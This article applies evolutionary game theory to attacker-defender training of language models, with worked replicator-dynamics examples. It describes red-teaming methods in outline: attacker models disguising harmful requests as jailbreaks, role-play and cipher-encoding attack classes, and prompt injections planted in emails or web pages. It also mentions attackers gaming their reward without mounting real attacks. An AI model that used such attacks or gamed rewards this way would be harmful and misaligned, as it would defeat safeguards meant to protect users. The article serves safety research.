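# Evolutionary arms-race models applied to attacker-defender training of language models

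## Attackers, defenders and the evolutionary model

Attacker-defender training is a method for making language models harder to misuse. Developers train one model, the attacker, to write inputs that make a second model, the defender, misbehave. They train the defender to answer those inputs safely while remaining useful to other users. Each model learns from the other's latest outputs, so both face an opponent that keeps changing.

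Biology has many such pairs, including parasites and hosts, and predators and prey. Since the 1970s, researchers have modelled them with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well against the current opposition become more common and those that do badly die out. The theory makes fairly definite predictions about when two populations that adapt to each other will cycle through strategies, reach a stable state or escalate. Researchers who train attackers and defenders have borrowed the vocabulary, and some of their papers have "co-evolution" in the title. But a trained network is not a population of animals, so the predictions apply only to the extent that training works like evolution.

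### One round of training

A round begins with a seed request, a plain sentence from a dataset. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version called Self-RedTeam. Half of its 26,000 seeds are requests for something harmful, such as a program that deletes government files, and the rest are similar-looking but harmless requests, such as one for a program that reads public government files.

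The attacker rewrites the seed. It should turn a harmful seed into a less conspicuous request with the same intent, and a harmless seed into a request that looks suspicious but asks for nothing wrong. A harmful rewrite that works is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to withhold. The defender sees only the rewritten request and either answers or refuses it. The judge, a model or program, then decides who won. In Self-RedTeam, the judge is a separate classifier that labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

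Those labels determine each side's reward. The defender gains a set amount if its answer is harmless and loses that amount if it is harmful. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the reverse. If both amounts are 1, the defender scores +2 for refusing a harmful request, −2 for complying with it, +2 for helping with a harmless request and 0 for refusing one. The attacker gets the same numbers with the sign reversed, plus some smaller terms, one of which rewards it for preserving the seed's intent. The harmless seeds prevent a defender that refuses everything from getting a perfect score. Its average drops from 2 to 1 because of over-refusal (refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful).

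Last, both roles learn from the result by reinforcement learning, a procedure that makes outputs with good rewards more likely and outputs with poor rewards less likely. It changes the model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each possible output for each input. Many of the newer systems use a variant that samples a group of outputs for the same input and grades each one against the others:

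advantage of an output = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

An output with a positive advantage becomes more likely. In the standard evolutionary model, whether a strategy spreads also depends on how it compares with an average, which is one reason to take the analogy seriously. Training continues for thousands of rounds, and the usual measure of progress is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the defender produces the outcome the attacker wanted.

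The same loop applies to prompt injection, where the attack is an instruction that conflicts with what the developer or user wants, often planted in material that the defender reads during a task. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let the attacker edit, for example, the body of one email or part of one web page. The defender should ignore the planted instruction and finish the task. Both sides can fail at once, because the defender may ignore the instruction but still do the task badly.

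### From human red teams to joint training

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. *STAR* (2024) quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products". At first people wrote the attacks by hand, and Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a dataset of 38,961 of them.

In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies as offensive. Training the attacker with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on one pattern that worked. The chatbot stayed fixed throughout, though near the end of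 the paper Perez and colleagues suggest training both models jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and a second learns to spot them.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained both the attacker and the defender, though without reinforcement learning. In each round the attacker wrote variations on attacks that had worked before, and the defender answered them. Scoring models then selected the successful attacks as training examples for the attacker, and the answers that were both safe and helpful as training examples for the defender. After four rounds the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7%. Of all the systems described here, this one looks most like biological reproduction, because only successful attacks leave descendants that resemble them.

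Methods that train attacker and defender at the same time with reinforcement learning appeared in 2025 and 2026, and researchers disagree about whether one model should play both roles. Liu and colleagues use a single model, and so does *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026). Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, think this is a mistake because a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is already unsafe as a defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, add that the opposing goals push the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in opposite directions. Both groups train two separate models.

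However, they differ in when they train each model. Paulus and colleagues update the two models concurrently, while Wen and colleagues freeze one and train the other, then swap. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also alternate, but first train the attacker against a frozen model so that the defender does not dominate from the start. In the largest effort so far, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained their attacker against a collection of defenders, using about as much computation as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

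Attacker-defender training has also run into problems. *CHASE* (2026) lists two ways naive joint training can fail: the attacker finds ways to collect reward without mounting a real attack, and the defender stops being useful. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, report that attackers collapse onto a handful of strategies and that defenders lose their resistance to attacks they no longer meet. The loss of unused defenses is also familiar in evolutionary biology.

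### The contest as a payoff table

Game theory describes a contest with a payoff table, which has a row for each of one side's options, a column for each of the other side's, and the players' payoffs in the cells. Suppose attackers have only two classes of attack, role-play (presenting the request as fiction) and encoding (writing it in a cipher), and a defender can train thoroughly against only one of them. The cells below give invented attack success rates in per cent.

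| | Defender trained against role-play | Defender trained against encoding |
|---|---|---|
| **Role-play attack** | 10 | 50 |
| **Encoded attack** | 30 | 10 |

The attacker is trained to raise a score and the defender to lower it. If the defender's payoff is the attacker's with the sign reversed, the game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

A pure strategy is one row or one column, played every time. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. When everyone attacks by role-play, the defender's best response is to train against role-play. The attacker's best response to that is encoding. The defender then does best to train against encoding, which makes role-play the attacker's best response again. Whichever pair of pure strategies the two sides play, one of them can do better by switching.

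A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the pure ones, and here it brings the chase to rest. Let the attacker use role-play one time in three and encoding two times in three: the success rate is then about 23% whichever defender it meets. Let the defender prepare for role-play two times in three, and the success rate is again about 23% whichever attack arrives. Neither side can gain by changing alone, and a pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. (The attacker uses its more dangerous weapon less often, which looks odd until one notices that the defender guards against it more.)

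Evolutionary game theory uses the same payoff table but treats the fractions as shares of a population. In a large population of attackers that each know only one trick, "one third role-play" means that a third of them are role-players. No attacker chooses its strategy, but the make-up of the population changes over time. In the usual model, replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, describe the standard evolutionary setting as a single large population of animals that compete with one another, with rock-paper-scissors as the stock example. Modelling attackers and defenders requires two populations, one for the rows of the table and one for the columns.

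In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) keep a population of attacker policies, each standing in for a human expert with a particular background, and look for a weighting of them close to a Nash equilibrium. Most systems have no such population, so the evolutionary analogy depends on treating a single policy as one, with each possible output as a strategy and its probability as that strategy's share. This description is valid because a policy is a probability distribution (strictly, one distribution for each input), but it does not imply that the probabilities change in the way a population's shares would.

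Real training games are also seldom exactly zero-sum. Yu and colleagues, for instance, give the attacker a bonus for variety without reducing the defender's reward. Paulus and colleagues argue that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer, and a defender trained against that learns little about safety. They therefore reward the attacker only when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The evolutionary model can handle both zero-sum and non-zero-sum payoffs, but its predictions differ between them.

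### Cycling, convergence and escalation

Two populations that adapt to each other can do broadly three things.

Attackers and defenders can cycle, with old strategies returning after their counters have been lost and neither side making lasting progress. For example, when role-play attacks are common, defences against them spread. Attackers then switch to encoding, and defenders follow. The defence against role-play disappears because it is no longer needed, and role-play attacks return and work as well as before. Boone and Piliouras prove that replicator dynamics behave in a very similar way forever in zero-sum games of the rock-paper-scissors kind. In training, cycling would mean that a developer repeatedly has to teach a model to resist attacks it had already learned to resist.

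They can also converge to a stable state, in which the shares stop changing. The strongest form of stability is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once the strategy is common. Whether convergence is a good outcome depends on where the shares settle. In the invented table above, they settle at a point where nearly a quarter of attacks get through.

Developers hope for escalation, in which later attackers and defenders do better than earlier ones against all opponents, old and new. A fixed payoff table limits escalation. The table may contain a series of increasingly strong strategies, but once players reach the strongest, further escalation requires someone to invent new ones.

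Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes from the attack success rate during training alone. A rate that hovers around 23% for a month could reflect a settled equilibrium, a fast cycle whose ups and downs average out, or two sides improving quickly at the same pace. Biologists use the term Red Queen dynamics for continual adaptation that is needed just to keep pace with an adapting opponent. To tell which outcome is occurring, researchers have to save copies of both models throughout training (checkpoints) and test attackers from each stage against defenders from every stage, a procedure known as cross-play.

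### What the evolutionary model assumes

The simplest form of the model rests on the assumptions below, all of which are doubtful for language-model training. These doubts do not rule out using the model. Animals do not satisfy the assumptions exactly either, and a prediction that depends little on an assumption may hold even if that assumption is false.

| Assumption of the evolutionary model | Feature of language-model training that may violate it |
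|---|---|
| **A fixed list of strategies.** Every possible attack and defence is in the table from the start. | The attacker can write any text. Wallace and colleagues saw some classes of attack emerge only late in training. |
| **Fixed payoffs.** A given attack against a given defence always earns the same. | Rewards depend on the judge and on added bonuses. Yu and colleagues pay more for classes of attack that are rare in the record of past successes, so an attack's value changes as that record grows. |
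| **Offspring copy their parent's strategy.** Success multiplies one strategy and leaves the others as they were. | All outputs depend on the same weights, so an update that favours one output also changes the probabilities of others, including some the model has never tried. |
| **Large, separate populations.** Chance hardly matters, and attackers and defenders do not interbreed. | There is often one attacker and one defender, and Liu and colleagues use a single model for both. |
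| **Small, continuous steps.** Both populations change smoothly and at the same time. | Updates come in jumps. Bullwinkel and colleagues freeze one model for a block of steps while the other learns. |
| **Simultaneous moves.** Neither side sees what the other has done before it acts. | The defender reads the attack before it answers, which is why Wen and colleagues treat the game as sequential. |

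## What the replicator equation predicts

Replicator dynamics usually predict an endless chase between two populations that compete only with each other. A game with two attacks and two defences is enough to show why, and small changes to its payoffs show when the chase stops.

### From success to growth

Imagine a large population of attackers that each know one attack, and a large population of defenders that each have one guard, meaning a defence that works better against some attacks than others. Attackers and defenders meet at random. Suppose the number of attackers using a particular attack grows at a rate equal to that attack's average payoff. The attacker population as a whole then grows at the average payoff of all its members, and the attack's share of the population grows at the difference:

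growth rate of an attack's share = that attack's payoff − the average payoff of all attackers

The same rule holds for guards. Write xᵢ for the share of attack i, yⱼ for the share of guard j, A for the attackers' payoff table and B for the defenders', and let a prime mark the rate of change over time. The two-population replicator equations are then

xᵢ′ = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

yⱼ′ = yⱼ[(Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx]

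Here (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of attack i against the current mix of guards, and x·Ay is the average payoff over all attackers. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) lists two essential assumptions. The first is that there is no mutation, so a strategy absent at the start stays absent. The second is that the difference between two strategies' growth rates equals the difference between their average payoffs.

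The replicator equation doesn't require reproduction. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out that strategies can also spread by learning, copying or infection. If attackers occasionally look at one another and copy a more successful attack with a probability proportional to the gain, the spread of attacks follows the same equation. The equation describes people swapping jailbreaks on a forum at least as well as it describes parasites.

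### Two attacks and two guards

Take two attacks, A and B, and two guards, 1 and 2, with these invented probabilities of a successful attack:

| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Attack B** | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Let x be the share of attackers using A and y the share of defenders with guard 1. Attack A succeeds on average with probability 0.1y + 0.8(1 − y), or 0.8 − 0.7y. Attack B succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.4y. The lead of A over B is therefore 0.6 − 1.1y. With only two attacks, A's lead over the population average is (1 − x) times its lead over B, which gives

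x′ = x(1 − x)(0.6 − 1.1y)

A defender's payoff is the success rate with the sign reversed: −(0.6 − 0.5x) for guard 1 and −(0.2 + 0.6x) for guard 2. Guard 1 leads by 1.1x − 0.4, so

y′ = y(1 − y)(1.1x − 0.4)

The last bracket in each equation depends only on the other side's share. Attack A spreads while fewer than 6/11 of defenders (55%) have guard 1, and guard 1 spreads while more than 4/11 of attackers (36%) use A. If both shares are exactly at those values, neither changes. This rest point is the game's Nash equilibrium, where each attack succeeds about 41.8% of the time.

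The populations circle the equilibrium from any other starting point that includes all four strategies. The table shows one loop, starting when guard 1 is rare.

| Point on the loop | Share of attack A | Share of guard 1 | Success of the best attack against the current guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 at its rarest | 36% | 15% | 69% (A) |
| Attack A at its most common | 79% | 55% | 42% (either) |
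| Guard 1 at its most common | 36% | 90% | 56% (B) |
| Attack A at its rarest | 6% | 55% | 42% (either) |

This is the same cycle as the one between role-play and encoding attacks. Each attack spreads until the defense against it becomes common, and then the other attack takes over.

The overall attack success rate is 41.8% at each of the four points in the table. Between them it climbs to about 52%, drops to 32%, climbs to 49% and drops to 34%. Because it rises and falls twice per loop, a plot of the success rate alone would seem to show twice as many cycles as there are.

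A small loop near the equilibrium takes about 24 time units. In one unit, a strategy with a lead of 1 would multiply its odds by e (about 2.7). Wider loops take longer because a very rare strategy needs time to recover.

### Why the loop closes

The populations might be expected to spiral inwards as each side learns. To see why they do not, divide one equation by the other. Time drops out, the terms in x and y separate, and integration gives a quantity that stays constant:

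H = 0.4 ln x + 0.7 ln(1 − x) + 0.6 ln y + 0.5 ln(1 − y)

H is highest at the equilibrium, where it is about −1.48, and it falls without limit towards the edges, where some strategy disappears. Each value below the maximum corresponds to one closed curve around the equilibrium. The loop in the table has H ≈ −1.94, and populations that start on it stay on it. Hofbauer gives the general formula for games with two strategies on each side and notes that these equations closely resemble the classical predator-prey equations.

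Apart from a scale factor and an added constant, H is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the current shares, summed over both populations. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Boone and Piliouras prove that this sum stays constant in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, one in which every strategy has a positive share. The two populations together therefore get no closer to equilibrium, even though both respond to their payoffs at every moment.

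Two runs that begin at different distances from equilibrium therefore follow different loops forever, and no loop attracts nearby trajectories. Engel and Piliouras (2023), in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, compare this regularity to that of an idealised pendulum. Like the motion of a frictionless pendulum, the loop is easy to disturb. Discrete steps, mutation or random shocks to the payoffs can all make it shrink or grow.

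### Averages settle even though the populations do not

The odds of attack A, x/(1 − x), grow at the rate 0.6 − 1.1y. Over one full loop the odds return to their starting value, so their growth rate averages zero and y averages exactly 6/11. Applying the same argument to guard 1 gives an average x of 4/11. A slightly longer calculation gives an average attack success rate of 41.8%.

So the time average equals the Nash equilibrium, although the populations may never visit it. For larger zero-sum games, the usual proof uses regret, the average amount by which a player has fallen short of the best single strategy in hindsight. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that regret under replicator dynamics is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. For an attacker population that starts with equal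 shares of A and B, the constant is ln 2, so after 100 time units its regret is at most 0.7 percentage points of attack success. When both sides of a zero-sum game have little regret, their average strategies must be close to equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also stress that low regret reveals little about how a system behaves over time, because regret can be equally low whether the system converges, cycles or behaves chaotically. That behaviour matters to a developer because they normally release one checkpoint, not an average over all of training. If the defender population in the table were frozen when guard 1 was at its rarest, attackers who noticed would use A and succeed 69% of the time, compared with a long-run average of 42%.

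### More strategies, and strategies that die out

A real contest has far more than two attacks. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, populations from almost every starting point return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This behavior is called Poincaré recurrence. The result holds for replicator dynamics and a wider family of learning rules, even when the two sides use different rules from that family.

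The proof relies on two properties. First, a set of starting points, plotted by the logarithms of the ratios between shares, keeps its volume as it moves, so it cannot shrink to a point. This holds because an attack's payoff depends on the guards it meets, not on the shares of other attacks. Second, the distance from equilibrium is conserved, which keeps the points away from the edges. Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system with both properties must keep returning close to where it started.

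A recurrent path returns close to earlier states but need not repeat them exactly. With two strategies per side, the populations do repeat exactly, but with three or more the path can be irregular, and Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors between two populations. Old attacks would still return, but at no fixed interval, so searching training logs for a regular cycle could miss them.

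Boone and Piliouras prove that when a single population plays a zero-sum game against itself, recurrence occurs if and only if an interior equilibrium exists, and that otherwise every strategy that belongs to no equilibrium dies out. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two populations. The frequencies of the surviving strategies then generally continue to cycle.

An attack can die out even if it is never the worst choice against any guard. Suppose the example also includes an attack C that succeeds 40% of the time against either guard. C succeeds more often than A against guard 1 and more often than B against guard 2, but it dies out because a mixture of A and B in equilibrium proportions succeeds 41.8% of the time against both guards. If C succeeded 45% of the time, A and B would die out instead.

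The loss of weak strategies also doesn't determine whether the rest will settle. Boone and Piliouras add a fourth option, "fork", to rock-paper-scissors, and it loses heavily to the other three. Fork dies out from both starting points they compare. Starting with equal shares of all four, the population converges to equal shares of rock, paper and scissors. Starting with a little less rock and a little more paper, it ends up cycling forever.

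### When one guard is simply better

The chase in the example depends on each guard having a weakness that the other lacks. Suppose developers improve guard 1 so that attack B succeeds against it with probability 0.15 instead of 0.6, and leave the other three numbers alone. Guard 1 is now better against both attacks, and the equations become

x′ = x(1 − x)(0.6 − 0.65y)

y′ = y(1 − y)(0.05 + 0.65x)

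The bracket in the second equation is always positive, so guard 1 spreads whatever the attackers do. Attack A may spread at first, while many defenders still have guard 2. Once guard 1 passes about 92% of the defender population, B becomes the better attack and A declines. The populations converge to attack B and guard 1, where attacks succeed 15% of the time.

The last stage is slow because attack B's payoff against guard 1 is only 0.05 higher than attack A's. At that rate, the odds of A take about 14 time units to halve. Someone who stopped watching early might mistake the mixture of attacks for a lasting one.

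Hofbauer and Sigmund show that dominated strategies can disappear in stages. Once guard 2 is gone, A is dominated in the remaining game, so it disappears too. The outcome is stable because it is a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is its only best response, so a population that moves away from it loses payoff.

The replicator equation predicts that attackers and defenders will keep adapting to each other if a developer strengthens a defence against one attack while weakening it against another. This adaptation stops if the new defence is at least somewhat better against every attack.

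### Why no mixture is evolutionarily stable

The equilibrium of the original example is weakly stable, meaning that populations that start near it stay near it. It is not evolutionarily stable, because no mixed strategy can be in a contest between separate roles. *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten 1978, published in a journal in 1980) is the standard source for this theorem.

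A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions. First, no rare alternative does better against it than it does against itself. Second, if an alternative does equally well against it, the strategy does better against that alternative than the alternative does against itself. In a mixed equilibrium, every strategy in the mixture does equally well against the mixture, so stability depends on the second condition.

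Within a single population, a mixture of strategies can be stable. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals contest a resource worth R in fitness, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that reduces its fitness by C. When C is larger than R, the stable mixture contains a share R/C of hawks, which fight, and the rest are doves, which give way. If the share of hawks rises above this level, they meet and injure one another more often, which brings their share back down.

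When attacker and defender are separate roles, defenders never meet other defenders, so selection can't remove a mutant defence that does exactly as well as the current one against the current attack. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gives a short proof. Suppose each individual carries the instructions "as attacker play x, as defender play y", and some other defence does exactly as well as y against x. A mutant that carries x and this other defence earns the same as everyone else, whether it meets ordinary individuals or other mutants. Only strict Nash equilibria rule out such ties, and they are always pure.

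Geritz applies this to Hawk-Dove by letting one animal own the territory and the other intrude. When C exceeds R, two pure conventions replace the stable mixture. Either owners fight and intruders give way, or the reverse.

The original game of two attacks and two guards has no pure equilibrium, so it has no evolutionarily stable strategy. Suppose the populations are at rest and the share of guard 1 rises from 55% to 60%. Both guards still earn the same payoff, so selection among the defenders doesn't push the share back. The attackers then shift towards B, which makes guard 2 more useful and starts a new loop.

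The theorem still applies when one model plays both roles. In a system such as Self-RedTeam, the model can base its behavior on its role, so a pair of instructions, one for attacking and one for defending, fairly describes its strategy.

### When the payoffs do not sum to zero

Suppose guard 1 in the original example causes some over-refusal, which lowers the defender's payoff by 0.1 against every attack. The attackers' equation stays the same, and the defenders' becomes y′ = y(1 − y)(1.1x − 0.5). The rest point moves from x = 4/11 to x = 5/11, while y stays at 6/11.

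The cost falls on the defenders but changes the attackers' mixture, because guard 1 now offsets its cost only if attack A is more common. Attack success at the rest point is still 41.8%, and the populations still follow closed loops. The game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because a cost that depends only on the guard could also be added to the attackers' payoffs without changing which attack they prefer.

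Other payoffs can produce very different behaviour. In a game with two strategies per side, the populations cycle around an interior rest point if more of attack A raises the relative payoff of guard 1, while more of guard 1 lowers that of attack A. If both effects have the same sign, the rest point is a saddle. The populations may approach it for a while before moving to one of two corners, depending on where they started.

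Hofbauer and Sigmund show that with more strategies, whatever the payoffs, no mixed state attracts nearby states when two populations interact only with each other. A rest point does so if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Rewarding the defender for usefulness, or the attacker for variety, therefore cannot by itself make a mixture of fixed strategies attract nearby states under these equations.

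If the game is not a rescaled zero-sum game, even the weaker stability of the loops may disappear. Hofbauer finds that with three strategies per side, a mixed rest point that looks like the centre of a set of loops is generally unstable. The drift near this point is so slow that "one has to be patient" to see it in a simulation, Hofbauer writes. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjecture that an isolated mixed state can be stable only if neither side can gain from a change without the other losing, a condition that characterises rescaled zero-sum games.

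### A replicator model of cyberattacks

*Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent application to security, and its payoffs are of this more general kind. It models a population of attackers who either attack or do nothing, and a population of defenders who either pay for protection or do not. The system under attack is worth w. Attacking costs cₐ and brings bₐ if it succeeds. Defence costs c_d and works with probability v, and b_d is the defender's benefit from not being breached. Without fines for attackers, which the paper adds later, the payoffs are as follows.

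| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | Defender: 0<br>Attacker: 0 | Defender: −w<br>Attacker: bₐ − cₐ |
| **Defence** | Defender: b_d − c_d<br>Attacker: 0 | Defender: v·b_d − (1 − v)w − c_d<br>Attacker: (1 − v)bₐ − cₐ |

The replicator equations have a rest point at each of the four corners and sometimes a fifth in the interior. Bashir and colleagues assume that each side's benefit exceeds its cost (bₐ > cₐ and b_d > c_d). Under these assumptions, the stability of the rest points depends on two comparisons.

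| Rest point | Stable when |
|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | Never |
| No defence, attack | c_d > v(b_d + w) |
| Defence, no attack | cₐ > (1 − v)bₐ |
| Defence, attack | c_d < v(b_d + w) and cₐ < (1 − v)bₐ |
| Interior mixture | Never |

(For defence without attack, the paper's text has 1 + v where its own eigenvalues, the numbers that determine stability, give 1 − v.)

Bashir and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of parameters at random. In 98.4% of them exactly one rest point was stable, and in the other 1.6% two were. The most common stable outcome, at 39.8%, was permanent attack against permanent defence, which they describe as a "continuous war". Defence without attack came second, but became the most common outcome once they introduced even modest fines for attackers. They never found the peaceful state with neither attack nor defence, because their assumptions ruled it out: when no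 one defends, attacking is always advantageous.

The payoffs prevent cycles in all of these games. When the interior point exists, more defence makes attacking less profitable, and more attacking makes defence less profitable. Because both effects have the same sign, the interior point must be a saddle under Bashir and colleagues' assumptions, so the two sides don't cycle around it. Bashir and colleagues found numerically that the point was never stable, and it is a saddle in the example they plot.

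Defence has a smaller advantage when attacks are common, which seems strange but results from a single cell of the payoff table. When nobody attacks, a protected system receives b_d for not being breached, while an unprotected system receives nothing, even though it has not been breached either. If the unprotected system also received b_d, protection would bring no benefit in the absence of attacks, and defenders would drop it. Defence without attack would then no longer be stable, and with c_d < v(b_d + w) and cₐ > (1 − v)bₐ the two populations would follow closed loops, with attacks returning whenever protection declined.

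The original cell could still be right if b_d represents a benefit of visible security itself, such as customers' trust. But the prediction of convergence depends on that choice. Bashir and colleagues compare their results with records of attacks on organisations from 2014 to 2020 and find, among other things, that organisations with stronger prevention suffer fewer successful attacks. Either version of the payoffs would fit that pattern, because the pattern does not show whether attack and defence rise and fall over time.

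The model assumes infinite populations, random one-to-one encounters and fixed parameters. Its attackers choose whether to attack, whereas in attacker-defender training the attacker always attacks and has to learn how. The model's choice is therefore a poor match for the choice between attack methods such as role-play and encoding.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) drops the assumption of infinite populations in a model of attack and AI-assisted defence. Chance can eliminate a strategy completely in a finite population, so the paper models jumps between states in which every member of a population uses the same strategy, and calculates how much time the system spends in each state. The long-run outcome depends most on the cost of attacking, the attacker's benefit and the effectiveness of the AI-assisted defence, and less on the value of the asset, the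 cost of defence and the defender's benefit.

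## What makes the cycle shrink or grow

The closed loops in the two-attack example depend on an exact balance, and almost any change to the update rule upsets it. Some changes make the loops grow until strategies nearly disappear, and others make them shrink to a point.

It helps to plot the populations by their log odds, u = ln[x/(1 − x)] for attack A and v = ln[y/(1 − y)] for guard 1. The replicator equations then become

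u′ = 0.6 − 1.1y

v′ = 1.1x − 0.4

In these coordinates, −H is bowl-shaped, with the equilibrium at the bottom. The replicator equation moves the populations around the bowl at a constant height. Any extra outward motion moves them higher, which makes the cycle grow, and any friction moves them lower, which makes it shrink.

### Finite steps

Training proceeds in discrete steps. The standard discrete version of the replicator equation is multiplicative weights, which multiplies each strategy's share by e^(ε × payoff), where ε is the step size, and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. Each step changes the log odds of attack A by ε(0.6 − 1.1y) and those of guard 1 by ε(1.1x − 0.4).

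Each step follows a straight line tangent to the current loop. The loop curves away from the line, so the step always ends outside it. Near the equilibrium, a step of size ε multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about √(1 + 0.069ε²). When ε is 1, the factor is 1.034, so the distance doubles in about 21 steps, slightly less than one trip around the loop.

Smaller steps only slow this growth. With a step size of 0.1, the distance takes about 2,000 steps to double, which is 200 time units instead of 21.

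Eventually the populations spend nearly all their time close to the corners, where almost every attacker uses the same attack and almost every defender has the same guard. The attack success rate then jumps from 80% to 10%, then to 60%, 20% and back to 80%, staying longer at each value as the spiral widens. The long-run average is still close to 41.8%.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that multiplicative weights moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary in any zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. Their result also covers step sizes that differ between players or decrease over time, a wider family of learning rules, and networks of more than two players. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proves convergence to the boundary for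 any constant step size, and notes that some researchers had expected the discrete rule to behave like the replicator equation.

Sampling does not shrink the cycle either. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), players learn from randomly drawn moves instead of exact average payoffs. Their time-averaged strategies approach the neighbourhood of equilibrium, but their actual strategies go to the boundary of the strategy space with probability 1.

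Good averages are particular to zero-sum games. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes players with strongly aligned interests who learn with fixed step sizes. Their behaviour can be chaotic, and they can do worse than at equilibrium even on average.

The outward spiral stops if the two sides take turns, with the attackers updating first and the defenders then responding to the new mix of attacks. In the example with a step size of 1, taking turns keeps small orbits from growing or shrinking. Boone and Piliouras point to a related technique from physics, leapfrog integration, that restores recurrence in zero-sum games.

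When language-model systems train the attacker and defender in turns, each turn lasts many steps, and its length affects whether the cycle grows. In the example, small orbits don't grow if turns last up to seven steps, but with turns of eight or more, each side overshoots by a larger amount every time.

### Chaos

Discrete steps also make the timing of the cycle hard to predict. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) follow a small set of starting points, plotted by each strategy's cumulative payoff. The replicator equation preserves the volume of this set, but multiplicative weights makes it grow exponentially while the shares stay away from the boundary. In the two-attack example with a step size of 1, the set's area grows by about 7% per step near the equilibrium.

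Exponential growth in volume forces some of the points apart. A tiny difference doubles in a time at most proportional to 1/ε², so two runs that begin almost identically can end up at different stages of the cycle. The same argument gives another proof that play approaches the boundary. Cumulative payoffs can change only by a limited amount per step, so the volume cannot grow exponentially forever, and some starting points must lead close to the boundary. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends this kind of analysis and finds that play goes to extremes in almost all zero-sum games.

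Chaos can occur without discrete steps if the game has enough strategies. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated the continuous equations for rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gave one player a small gain at the other's expense. Every orbit was regular when the tie payoff was zero. They report measurements for five starting points, of which three gave chaotic orbits at a tie payoff of 0.25 and four did at 0.5. In the fastest-diverging case at 0.25, a small difference between two runs grew by a factor of e about every 20 time units.

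Regular and chaotic orbits lie so close together that Sato and colleagues could not predict which kind an arbitrary starting point would produce. This kind of chaos requires at least four free variables. Two-player rock-paper-scissors has exactly four, two for each player, because each player's three shares must sum to 1. The two-attack example has only two, so it cannot be chaotic in this way.

### Mutation

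Mutation, which the replicator equation leaves out, has the opposite effect to finite steps. Suppose that members of both populations abandon their strategy at a rate of 0.05 per time unit and pick one of the two available strategies at random. The equations become

x′ = x(1 − x)(0.6 − 1.1y) + 0.05(0.5 − x)

y′ = y(1 − y)(1.1x − 0.4) + 0.05(0.5 − y)

The new terms pull each share towards one half. A rare strategy keeps receiving new users, so the swings weaken. The populations now spiral inwards, and a small orbit halves in size about every 13 time units.

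But mutation also moves the point where they settle, from about (0.364, 0.545) to about (0.376, 0.569). The new point is not a Nash equilibrium. Attack B succeeds there 42.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for either attack at the Nash equilibrium, and B fails to take over only because mutation keeps turning some of its users into users of A.

### A pull towards a reference mixture

Mutation is one example of a pull towards a fixed mixture, in this case equal shares. A learning rule can produce a similar pull by changing the reward. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, subtract a penalty from each strategy's payoff:

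penalty = α × ln(the strategy's share ÷ its share in the reference mixture)

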